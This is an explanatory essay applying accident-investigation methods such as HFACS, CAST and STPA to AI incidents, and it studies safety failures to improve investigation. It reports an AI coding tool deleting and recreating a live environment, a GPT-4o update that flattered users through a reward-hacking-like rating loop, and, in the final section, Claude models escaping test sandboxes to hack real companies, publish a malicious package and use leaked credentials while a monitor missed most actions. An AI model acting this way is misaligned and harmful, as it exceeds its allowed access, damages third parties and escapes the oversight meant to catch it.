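Investigators can explain an error better by finding out why the action made sense to the person at the time. Few engineers set out to cause an accident, so an action that looks absurd afterwards usually had a reason. Interviewers learn more by asking what the person saw, what they expected to happen and what else they were trying to do than by asking "Why didn't you check?" They can also ask other engineers what they would do in the same situation, without revealing the outcome. The answers may explain the action without showing that it was a good one.

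### The four levels of HFACS

Reason's "Swiss cheese" model pictures an organisation's defences as slices with holes in them, and an accident as what happens when the holes line up. Shappell and Wiegmann thought the model was persuasive but too vague to use, because it never specified what the holes were. They used more than 300 naval aviation accidents to draw up a list, and later refined it with data from other military and civilian bodies. It has four levels:

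1. **Unsafe acts** are the errors and violations of the people doing the work.
2. **Preconditions** include fatigue, distraction, overconfidence and poor coordination.
3. **Unsafe supervision** covers poor guidance, plans that put people at unacceptable risk, known problems left uncorrected, and supervisors' own violations.
4. **Organisational influences** are the allocation of money and staff, the working climate, and processes such as schedules and incentives.

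The 2000 version of HFACS had no precondition for the design of equipment. The later version has 19 categories across the four levels, including a precondition for the technological environment, which covers interfaces and displays. Anyone applying HFACS to software work would need that precondition.

The upper levels are meant to make investigators look beyond the cockpit. In January 1982 an airliner crashed into the Potomac River after its captain repeatedly rebuffed a first officer who said the engine instruments looked wrong. Shappell and Wiegmann suggest asking who paired a domineering captain with a junior first officer, a question the official report did not specifically address.

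The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has objected that HFACS moves the error higher up the organisation without explaining it. This is a fair warning, since "inadequate supervision" explains no more than "pilot error" if the analyst stops there.

### How far coders agree

Counting causes by category is of little use if people put the same cause in different categories. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016), 125 safety professionals classified 95 causes from real accidents after a two-day course. On average, two participants chose the same HFACS level 85% of the time and the same category 69%.

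Some of that agreement is due to chance, which Krippendorff's alpha corrects for. An alpha of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.79 for levels and 0.67 for categories. By a common convention, values of about 0.8 or higher are reliable and those between 0.667 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions, so the result for categories barely supports even those. Skill-based error, decision error and inadequate supervision were among the five least reliable categories. When 59 of the coders repeated the exercise two weeks later, they chose the same category only 78% of the time.

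Ergai and colleagues, who include the two developers of HFACS, conclude that it is reliable. Their coders had an easier task than real investigators, because they received each cause already written as a short statement. Other researchers have found much less agreement. Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, tested coders in Australian military air traffic control who had trained themselves from a workbook. Four controllers agreed on the category 36% of the time, and three human factors specialists did no better.

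The US military uses its own version, with 147 finer codes. In *A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense*, O'Connor (2008) had 123 naval aviators each use it to analyse one of two real mishaps. They agreed fairly well on which codes did not apply. But only seven codes were chosen by at least half of the 58 who analysed the aeroplane mishap, and none of the seven reached O'Connor's threshold for agreement. Two experts had picked 21 codes for the same mishap, and the aviators matched them more often than chance on only six. The experts saw a widespread routine violation, which only 14% of the aviators identified.

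Analysts' agreement on which codes don't apply can inflate the overall reliability figures. Burnham (2017), a specialist at the US Air Force Safety Center, complained that a review by HFACS's developers had counted three studies with this problem as evidence of reliability. He reported that the Air Force had stopped coding two classes of ground mishap because the military version of HFACS was unreliable. Shappell replied that the finer codes were not part of HFACS, and that cutting their number would have been wiser than dropping the framework.

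Shappell's reply answers the criticism of the military version better than it answers Olsen's results, though Olsen tested only seven people. HFACS is probably most useful to an AI lab as a list of places to look for causes. The lab would need much better evidence that its coders agree before relying on statistics about how many incidents came from "decision errors".

### The AWS interruption of December 2025

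In mid-December 2025, an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. The main press account is the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (February 2026). Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. They said Kiro had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee said engineers had let the AI resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages caused by such tools "small but entirely foreseeable".

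Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and denied that AI was the cause. It said the interruption was brief, affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and led no customers to contact it. It also said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Afterwards, Amazon trained staff and made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

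The newspaper's sources also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon told the newspaper that both incidents were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its own post, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon's two statements can both be true if the earlier outage affected only internal systems.

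Neither side is neutral. The sources are anonymous, and the article describes some employees as sceptical of AI tools, while Amazon sells Kiro and has reason to protect its reputation. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", which is not the same as denying that Kiro made the change. If the sources are right about the deletion, the deletion and the excessive permissions were both causal factors.

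HFACS helps to sort what the accounts contain from what an investigator would still need to ask:

| Level | Reported so far | Still to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | An engineer with overly broad permissions let Kiro make changes | Whether the "user" was this engineer or whoever set up the permissions, and whether the error was a slip, a mistake or a violation |
| Preconditions | Kiro asks for authorisation by default | Whether it asked this time, and what the engineer saw before the deletion |
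| Unsafe supervision | Employees describe an earlier outage with another AI tool | What managers changed after it |
| Organisational influences | AI tools had the operator's permissions, and the engineers did not need the usual second approval | Who decided this, and whether anyone had assessed the risk |

The organisational level also includes incentives. According to the Financial Times, Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking adoption closely. Neither account shows that the target influenced the engineer, but an investigator should ask whether it did.

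Amazon said that any tool could have caused the same problem. This is correct about the permissions, which would also have let a person delete the environment, but it doesn't show that a person would have done so. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but neither account includes figures that could be used to test this.

Amazon's new safeguard, mandatory peer review, also fits poorly with its diagnosis of user error. If one engineer's permissions were wrong, correcting them would have dealt with that error. Peer review changes the process for everyone with production access, which suggests that Amazon also found a missing barrier. "User error" would be a poor description of that cause, and of the cause at the contractor that blamed human error after AI models got out of its test environments.

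### Just culture and the substitution test

Investigators need people to be willing to answer these questions, and an engineer who expects to be fired has good reason to say as little as possible. Under a just culture policy, an employer protects people who report honest errors and reserves discipline for reckless or deliberate acts. James Reason describes a just culture as a shared understanding of the line between blameless and blameworthy actions, and considers it necessary for a culture in which people report problems. The policy is an employer's promise to its staff, which is separate from legal protection for people who report.

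Investigators often use the substitution test to help decide whether an individual is at fault. They ask whether a colleague with similar training and experience would have done the same thing in the same situation, with the same information. If so, disciplining the individual achieves little, because a replacement would probably make the same error. If AWS engineers routinely let Kiro work with their own permissions and without a second approval, the engineer in the December incident would pass the test.

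A "no" does not prove guilt, because the person may have been ill, poorly trained or new to the job. To justify discipline, the investigator would also need evidence that the person knew of a serious risk and ignored it, or meant to cause harm.

The main objection is that the test can excuse negligence. If a whole team approves code without reading it, every member passes, and the worse the team's habits are, the easier it is to pass. The reply is that the test only compares a person with their peers. When everyone would have done the same, responsibility moves up to whoever tolerated the practice, as Shappell and Wiegmann argue for routine violations. The investigator can then apply the test to the manager by asking whether comparable managers would have allowed the practice.

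This is a good reply if the investigation goes on to examine the managers who tolerated the practice, but it fails if those managers control the inquiry and close it once the engineer is cleared. An investigator should also put the question to peers from other teams or companies, because a specialised team at an AI lab may have only a handful of members, all with the same habits.

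## What do systems methods find that a chain of causes misses?

The substitution test can move responsibility from an engineer to a manager, and HFACS can move it from the act to the organisation, but investigators who use them are still looking for someone who did something wrong. In some accidents, though, every part works as its designers intended. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines on landing. Sensors on its legs gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. This was normal for the sensors, but the software's requirements did not include it, so the software treated the signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

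An analyst can still draw a fault tree for this crash, but will include the missing requirement only if they already suspect it. Nancy Leveson developed her methods for accidents like this one, which arise from interactions between parts that each work properly.

### Safety as a control problem

In Leveson's model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), safety means keeping a system within limits, which she calls constraints. If every airline chose its own schedule, too many aircraft might try to land at Heathrow at 5 pm. Air traffic control keeps them a safe distance apart. That separation is a property of the traffic as a whole, so inspecting each aircraft could not establish it.

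The analyst draws a control structure, a diagram of who controls what. Each controller (a person, a team or a program) sends commands, called control actions, to the process below it and receives feedback on the result. It also has a process model, its picture of the state of that process. A person's process model is a mental model, and a program's is a set of readings and assumptions. An arrow from one box to another doesn't mean that the lower one always obeys. For example, pilots can refuse an air traffic control instruction that would be dangerous to follow.

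Competent people make bad decisions when poor feedback gives them a wrong picture of the situation. The rudder pedals in a flight simulator at the University of Graz kept breaking, though the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator did not show this, so pilots braked harder and for longer than they needed to. The best remedy was to correct the software, because stronger pedals or a warning to the pilots would have treated only the symptom.

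A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which Leveson and Thomas illustrate with an aircraft's automatic brakes:

- The controller does not give the command when it is needed, so the brakes stay off after landing.
- The controller gives the command when it is harmful, such as during take-off. This includes braking by the wrong amount or on one side only.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
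- The command stops too soon or goes on too long, as when the brakes release before the aircraft has slowed down.

The same four apply to a manager who can halt a release.

### The steps of CAST

CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP) is the method for investigating an accident that has already happened. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) sets out nine steps, which the analyst can take in any convenient order:

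1. Identify the system and the hazard involved in the loss.
2. State the constraints that should have prevented the hazard.
3. Draw the control structure that was meant to enforce them.
4. List the events that led to the loss.
5. Work out why the controls on the physical process did not prevent the hazard.
6. Move up the structure and find out how and why each level allowed the inadequate control below it.
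7. Look for failures of coordination and communication.
8. Look for changes over time that weakened the controls.
9. Make recommendations.

Step 6 is usually the most important part of the analysis. If a constraint was broken, either nobody was responsible for enforcing it or whoever was responsible did not enforce it effectively. For every human decision, the analyst records what information the person had and lacked, what pressures and values influenced them, and what was wrong with their understanding of the process.

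Leveson demonstrates the method on Citichem, a fictional chemical plant where water gets into a storage tank and the resulting gas cloud kills more than 400 people. Her list of 26 events includes the rain, the faulty gauge and the jammed valve, but none of them explains why so many people were in the cloud's path. The company had built the plant in a remote place 30 years earlier, and the city had since grown towards it. Step 8 is meant to catch this kind of change.

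Leveson later regrouped the method into five steps. Joel Parker Henderson's *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, a summary of her handbook, includes a useful test for hindsight bias, which is to search the draft report for the phrases "should have", "could have" and "if only".

AcciMap, which Rasmussen introduced in 1997, is an older and simpler way to draw an accident across a whole organisation. The analyst divides a page into rows, usually with government at the top, then regulators, company management and technical management, and finally the actions of staff and the equipment they used. Each contributing decision or condition goes in its row, and arrows connect it to whatever it influenced. A reader can then trace how a budget cut led to a missing gauge. But the arrows show only the influences the analyst has found, whereas a control structure also makes it obvious when a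 decision-maker has no feedback. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists AcciMap, STAMP with CAST, HFACS and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method as the four widely used systems methods. Leveson and Thomas instead class HFACS with fault trees, as a method built on chains of failures.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

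OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave essentially one cause, which was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the training, the tests and the decision to launch. Willison (2025) found the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good outage postmortem. OpenAI did not use CAST, but it disclosed enough for an outsider to attempt most of its steps.

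The loss is harm to users who rely on the model's judgement, and the hazard is a released model that tells people what they want to hear. OpenAI already had a written constraint against this in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy.

The table covers the five controllers between the update and the public. OpenAI did not describe its staff's beliefs in these terms, so the third column is partly inference. For the automated tests and user trials, that column gives the assumption behind them.

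| Controller | What it saw | What it believed or assumed | Why the release looked sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training team | Separate tests of each change | Changes that help separately also help together | Each change had looked beneficial |
| Automated tests | Scores for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Good scores mean a useful model | The scores were generally good, and none tracked sycophancy |
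| User trials | Ratings, preferences and usage from a small group | Users' approval means a better model | The users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Their own conversations with the model | The main concern was tone and style | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Release decision-makers | Good scores, good trials and some testers' doubts | Measured approval outweighs an impression | Most of the evidence was favourable |

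The training team had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

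An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 3 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the scores by 1.2 points towards the flattering answer. With any one change, the frank answer still leads by 1.8 points, so all three pass when the team tests them separately. With all three together, the flattering answer leads by 0.6. Each separate test result is correct, and a five-whys chain that followed one change would end at something harmless by itself.

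The user trials were a weaker check than they seemed because they shared a source of error with the training. OpenAI acknowledges that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. If they do, training on ratings makes the model more agreeable, and a trial that also counts ratings records this as an improvement. This looks like a common-cause failure and also resembles reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. A short trial could also miss later harm, since a person may enjoy flattery today and be worse off for it after a month.

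The expert testers talked to the model themselves, in sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks", so they did not depend on that signal. Some reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the testers who worried about tone and style did not connect their concerns to that risk.

Their doubts did reach the people deciding on the release. They considered whether to withhold an update with good test results because of subjective impressions alone, and decided to launch it. OpenAI now calls this the wrong decision. Many managers at other companies would probably have made the same one, because the test results were more precise than the doubts.

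Asking who was responsible for enforcing the constraint produces the most useful finding. OpenAI's Model Spec had a rule against sycophancy, but none of the pre-release tests was meant to enforce it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI had researchers working on mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

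According to OpenAI, people had also begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier. As at Citichem, the hazard grew because more people were exposed to it while the controls stayed roughly the same.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good. The second change would fill the gap in responsibility. OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" phase for some models, with volunteers commenting before release. This phase might help if it collects detailed comments, but volunteers who enjoy agreeable answers would repeat the weakness of the earlier trials.

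OpenAI did not disclose who made the decision, whether there was a deadline, or how many testers had doubts, all of which an investigator with access to staff could ask about. It also published no experiment in which it removed the changes one at a time and retrained the model, so the explanation that the changes caused the problem in combination is plausible but unproven.

Older methods would have found some of this. Change analysis would probably have identified the new reward signal, and barrier analysis could have revealed the missing test. CAST makes it harder to stop at those findings, because the analyst has to explain why each controller's decision seemed reasonable and who was supposed to enforce the rule.

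### Are accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that managers could not eliminate such accidents, even if investigators could explain them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he described two properties of dangerous systems. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if each step quickly follows the last, with little slack to stop or recover. He argued that when a system has both properties, small failures will eventually combine into a serious accident, however careful the staff are. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add parts that can interact.

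Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and contradictory instruments kept the operators from understanding the reactor's condition. He concluded that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley replied that some organisations run such systems for years with very few serious accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, and called them high-reliability organisations. Staff there trained constantly, checked one another's work and treated small errors as warnings. In a crisis, whoever understood the problem best took charge. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor on the flight deck could suspend landings.

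Neither side has settled the matter. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, which may partly reflect luck. Perrow's claim is hard to refute, because a long period without an accident might only mean that one has not happened yet. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found enough near misses to favour Perrow, although no weapon had detonated by accident.

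The changes in the GPT-4o update interacted in a way nobody had planned, as Perrow describes, but they were not tightly coupled, and staff could restore the old version in about a day. The carrier comparison may be more useful to a lab. OpenAI's testers noticed that something was off, but unlike the sailor, they could not stop the operation.

### Normalisation of deviance

Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, studied why careful people come to accept a danger they can see, which complexity does not explain. Her case was the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. For years, engineers had documented hot gas eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets, but the erosion looked more acceptable each time a shuttle came back safely. The evening before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned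 that the cold might make the seals fail, but managers overruled them.

Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. When a practice violates a safety norm and no disaster follows, people repeat it until they regard it as normal. This can happen without anyone being reckless or dishonest. By 1986 the burden of proof had also reversed, so engineers who wanted to delay a launch had to show that it was unsafe.

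Safety researchers had noticed similar drift elsewhere. In *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors*, Stringfellow (2010) argues that even a safely designed system will drift towards higher risk if its designers ignore pressure for performance and efficiency.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, a paper from September, argue that the same thing is happening at AI labs. They draw four mechanisms from earlier research and illustrate them with *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners:

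- **Production pressure:** competition makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- **False assurance from prior success:** people treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.
- **Structural secrecy:** the division of labour keeps warnings from people who could act on them. Nobody has to hide anything.
- **Erosion of independent oversight:** the overseer comes to depend on the organisation it oversees, as when Boeing's employees did much of the certification work for the US aviation regulator.

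They believe all four are present at the leading labs, which compete intensely, rely on test scores and past releases as evidence of safety, separate safety staff from product staff, and largely write and enforce their own safety policies. A lab could therefore complete every safety process and still drift towards a disaster.

The GPT-4o update partly supports this argument. The burden of proof fell on the doubters, much as it did at NASA. Structural secrecy fits less well, because the testers' concerns reached the decision-makers, although the research on emotional reliance was separate from the release process. OpenAI disclosed nothing about deadlines or competition that would confirm production pressure. It also mentioned no outside body in its account of the release, so there was no sign of eroding oversight.

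Barkett and colleagues point out that AI has no mature standard, so whatever labs do becomes the standard. This is a problem for the wider argument that AI labs normalise deviance as NASA did. NASA engineers had a norm that the seals should not erode, and they gradually departed from it. A lab that never had a rule against something has not normalised a deviation from it, though the process may be just as dangerous. To show normalisation in Vaughan's sense, a researcher would have to find a lab's own earlier rule and document how staff came to accept exceptions.

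The way the cases were chosen also makes them weak evidence for a prediction. Barkett and colleagues picked three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in all five industries it examined. If the mechanisms are that widespread, finding them at a lab does not help much in predicting an accident. A comparison with organisations that faced the same pressures and avoided disaster would help, and the Berkeley researchers tried to study such organisations.

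Barkett and colleagues say they have no "smoking gun", because resignations by safety researchers and revisions of safety policies could be signs of drift or of organisations learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish the two, they propose looking at when policies change and in which direction. A lab that is learning would make its policies more specific or stricter after new safety information, while one that is normalising deviance would loosen them after competitive events, such as a rival's release. By this test, OpenAI's promise to let behaviour problems block a launch counts as learning, but it is a single promise made just after an embarrassment. A researcher would need to code many revisions at several labs, which Barkett and colleagues leave to others.

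One of their recommendations is that labs record safety objections, answer them in writing and send them to someone outside the management chain that is under pressure to release. This seems worthwhile even if the theory is wrong. To answer "the model feels off" in writing, someone at OpenAI in April 2025 would have had to work out what the testers had noticed.

### Looking for hazards in advance

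STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses the same control structure before anything goes wrong. The analyst defines the losses to prevent, draws the structure, checks every command in it against the four ways a control action can be unsafe, and works out what could cause each unsafe action. An analyst using STPA on the release process for GPT-4o would have asked how a manager might fail to withhold a sycophantic model, and what feedback that manager would need.

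*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a published scenario in which an AI company uses an agent for its own research. The analysis found causal factors that the original safety argument had not made explicit. Some were technical, but others concerned people and organisations. For example, security staff might lack the authority to shut a system down when research leaders objected, or nobody might check that a safeguard had taken effect.

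This suggests that STPA can direct attention to management as well as software, but it is not a strong test. Mylius worked from a published sketch that was not meant to be exhaustive, and he had no inside information from a lab. He accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same factors. He recommends that labs with no structured method try a pilot with one or two people and record the cost and any new hazards found.

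### Cost, stopping and ranking

The most common complaint about systems methods is that they take too much work. Leveson and Thomas reply that STPA has taken much less work than traditional methods, and that it found every scenario the older methods found and more. They developed or teach the method, and the comparisons they point to are mostly workshop presentations. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Finding the defects they identified earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If that estimate is right, the pilot was well worth the effort, but the estimate was made after the incidents had happened. A J. P. Thomas, apparently the handbook's co-author, also co-wrote Google's account.

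Five months is also a long time at an AI lab. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. A lab could not repeat a full analysis for each update, but it could keep the control structure and re-examine only the parts that the update affected. CAST is probably excessive for a small bug with an obvious cause.

Another objection is that the analysis has no natural end. An investigator of the GPT-4o update could ask why the sycophancy research was not part of the release process, then why it had too few staff, then why the company had other priorities, and end up at competition between AI companies. Leveson partly answers this by drawing a boundary around what the system's designers and operators can control, which resembles the IAEA's rule of stopping at causes the organisation can correct. The boundary limits how far out the analyst goes, but not how many questions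 to ask inside it, so investigators still need a budget and some judgement.

The objection about ranking is the most serious in practice, because a manager who receives 20 causes may fix the easiest five. CAST deliberately avoids naming one main cause. Leveson and Thomas suggest that analysts rank STPA's results by the losses they could lead to. This works before an accident, when some hazards threaten lives and others only money, but afterward it can't separate the causes, because they all contributed to the same loss.

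An investigator can compare corrective actions by how many other failures each would prevent. A sycophancy test would catch the next sycophantic model. Giving a named person the authority to block a release over any serious behaviour problem could also catch a manipulative or unreliable model, even if nobody had written a test for the problem. By that measure, OpenAI's change to its launch rules matters more than the new test, provided someone is willing to block a release when the metrics look good.

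## How did a contractor's tests let AI models into real organisations?

Between January and July 2026, four Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The Israeli security company Irregular had built the tests, and a misconfiguration in each one left open an internet connection that Irregular and Anthropic both believed was closed. Anthropic found three of the incidents in July and the fourth in August.

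### What the models did

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret text called the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

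In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it an address that clashed with another machine's. It tried to abandon the task, but the abort command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its test software. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also got onto the internet, took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

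In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the flag at its fictional company, so it attacked a real company with nearly the same name. An unreleased research model lost its target when the test environment shut down the target machine after 24 hours, as configured. The model then broke into another company's system nearby and stopped once it identified the company as real.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

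| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | The Opus 4.6 incident |
| April | The earliest of the other three |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its own transcripts and stops all cybersecurity tests the same day |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the three organisations, but reaches only two |
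| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first report |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident and later notifies the victim |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |

### Six months without an alarm

Anthropic found three incidents within about a day of starting to look. The evidence had been in its own files for up to three months, and the evidence of the January incident had been there longer. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed anything.

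This happened partly because hardly anyone was reading the transcripts. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and it did not publish the sample size. The incidents involved seven runs, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99⁷), and a 10% sample about a 52% chance. The reviewer would still have had to recognise what was happening.

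In early April Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to harden its defences, and roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. A test range of invented companies seemed low-risk because nothing in it was real. That view was reasonable in February 2025, when Anthropic began these tests with 40 challenges and a much weaker model. By 2026 the models were capable of real attacks, but the controls were still based on the earlier view.

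The danger was less obvious before OpenAI's disclosure than it may seem now, but that only partly excuses missing it. The prompt made a factual claim about the network, and an engineer could have tested at least part of it by trying to load an outside web page from each machine. Eight failed attempts to stop a run are also unusual in a log, whatever the reader believes about AI risk.

If someone had read that log in January, they might have prevented some of the later incidents. According to Anthropic, the January model got out by the same route the research model later used.

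### Who was supposed to stop it

| Barrier | Responsible | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating the test environment | Irregular | The internet connection was open |
| Checking the isolation before a run | Not clear | Neither company checked every route to the internet |
| Setting limits in the prompt | Anthropic | The prompt wrongly ruled out internet access and named no forbidden targets |
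| Letting the model give up | Anthropic | The abort command failed in January |
| Blocking hacking attempts | Anthropic | It had switched these safeguards off to measure the models' full ability |
| Watching the runs live | Not clear | Nobody intervened |
| Reading transcripts and network logs afterwards | Both companies | Neither reviewed them thoroughly enough |
| Defences outside the test | PyPI and the victims | PyPI removed the package, but the victims' systems let the models in |

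Several of these barriers depended on the first one. Anthropic wrote the prompt and switched off its safeguards on the assumption that Irregular had sealed the environment. Anyone who skimmed a transcript would probably have thought the real websites in it were part of the simulation. The school kitchen had the same kind of common-cause failure, because the cook and the server both trusted the allergen chart.

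The most important entries in the table are the two marked "not clear". Anthropic wrote that both companies could have validated the internet connections and reviewed the logs more thoroughly, and that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a decent attitude towards a contractor, and it fits the blameless postmortem approach that Anthropic says it follows. But it does not establish who was responsible at the time, so a CAST analyst would still have to find out whether anyone had the job of checking the seal.

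### Irregular's explanation

At a conference in London on 3 November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the incidents to human error and time pressure, Bloomberg reported. He said there had been a misunderstanding and that the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended for the specific tests". He called the fix "very straightforward".

Lahav's account may be true, but it explains very little. "Human error" could mean that an engineer forgot a setting or correctly followed a faulty instruction. Lahav also does not say what each party to the misunderstanding believed. Perhaps Irregular thought Anthropic wanted internet access for some tests, or each company expected the other to close the connection.

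Time pressure plausibly explains the original mistake, but it doesn't explain well why the mistake lasted from January to July, because even a rushed team would have had a chance to check again in those six months. An investigator would also want to know whose deadline it was. The labs use these tests to prepare a model for release, so the pressure on Irregular may have come from its customers' release dates.

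Lahav also said that the company solved the problem "during the same day where everything happened". Given the dates, he can only mean the day Irregular learned of it.

It is unclear whether there was a single mistake. An Irregular spokesperson told The Record that the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", but Anthropic describes several routes to the internet. In the Opus 4.7 test, the model's machine had direct access. The research model went through the machines it was attacking, and Mythos 5 used credentials it found during the task. One bad default setting could have left all these routes open, which would point to a faulty template. Alternatively, several people could have made similar mistakes, which would point to a company with no routine check.

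In its August post *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular wrote that internet access had been "unintentionally made available" and that its audit was still going on. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reported that the post added nothing to what the labs had already disclosed and did not give the total number of incidents. Irregular has a commercial reason to say little, and its lawyers may also be telling it to, but only Irregular could give a full account of how its staff configured the tests.

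METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, and its findings could fill some of these gaps, but it does not appear to have published any by early November. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic was about the use of AI in the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the hacking investigation.

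### How far did the fault extend?

If a valve at a nuclear plant fails because of a defective seal, the operator has to find every other valve with a seal from the same batch, including those that still work, before the problem counts as fixed. This is called an extent-of-condition review. The operator defines the fault, lists everything that could have it, and checks each item. The listing step is the most likely to go wrong. A list made from the memory of the people who fitted the seals will leave out any valve they have forgotten.

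Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. To save time, Anthropic had an AI agent do the searching. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, including the January incident. Anthropic discovered them only in August, while gathering material to share with METR.

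Anthropic used its beliefs about which runs had internet access to limit the search, even though the fault it was investigating was a false belief about internet access. A safer first list would have included every run in any environment built by Irregular, regardless of its supposed network access. But the quick search let Anthropic warn two victims within days. Anthropic is more open to criticism for publishing the result on 30 July without making clear that the list might be incomplete.

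For the second search, Anthropic collected roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as for the first. They came from its security testers, many tests unrelated to hacking, training environments and the logs of subordinate agents. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

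It is reassuring that the search found four known incidents, but this was a fairly easy test because the engineers knew what those cases looked like when they designed the search. A harder test would be to plant invented incidents of different kinds and count how many the search finds, or to have people read a random sample of the 98% that the first scan discarded.

Using Claude to read the transcripts is also a reason for caution. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's stated reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The large search did find the Mythos 5 incident, so it cannot have had this weakness to the same degree, but it might have missed a less dramatic case.

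The extent of cause also matters here, because the same weakness, a sandbox that nobody had confirmed was sealed, could exist elsewhere. Anthropic reviewed recent tests run on its own systems and found various misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none of these cases led to a break-in outside. These near misses show that the weakness was not limited to Irregular, so changing contractors would not have removed it.

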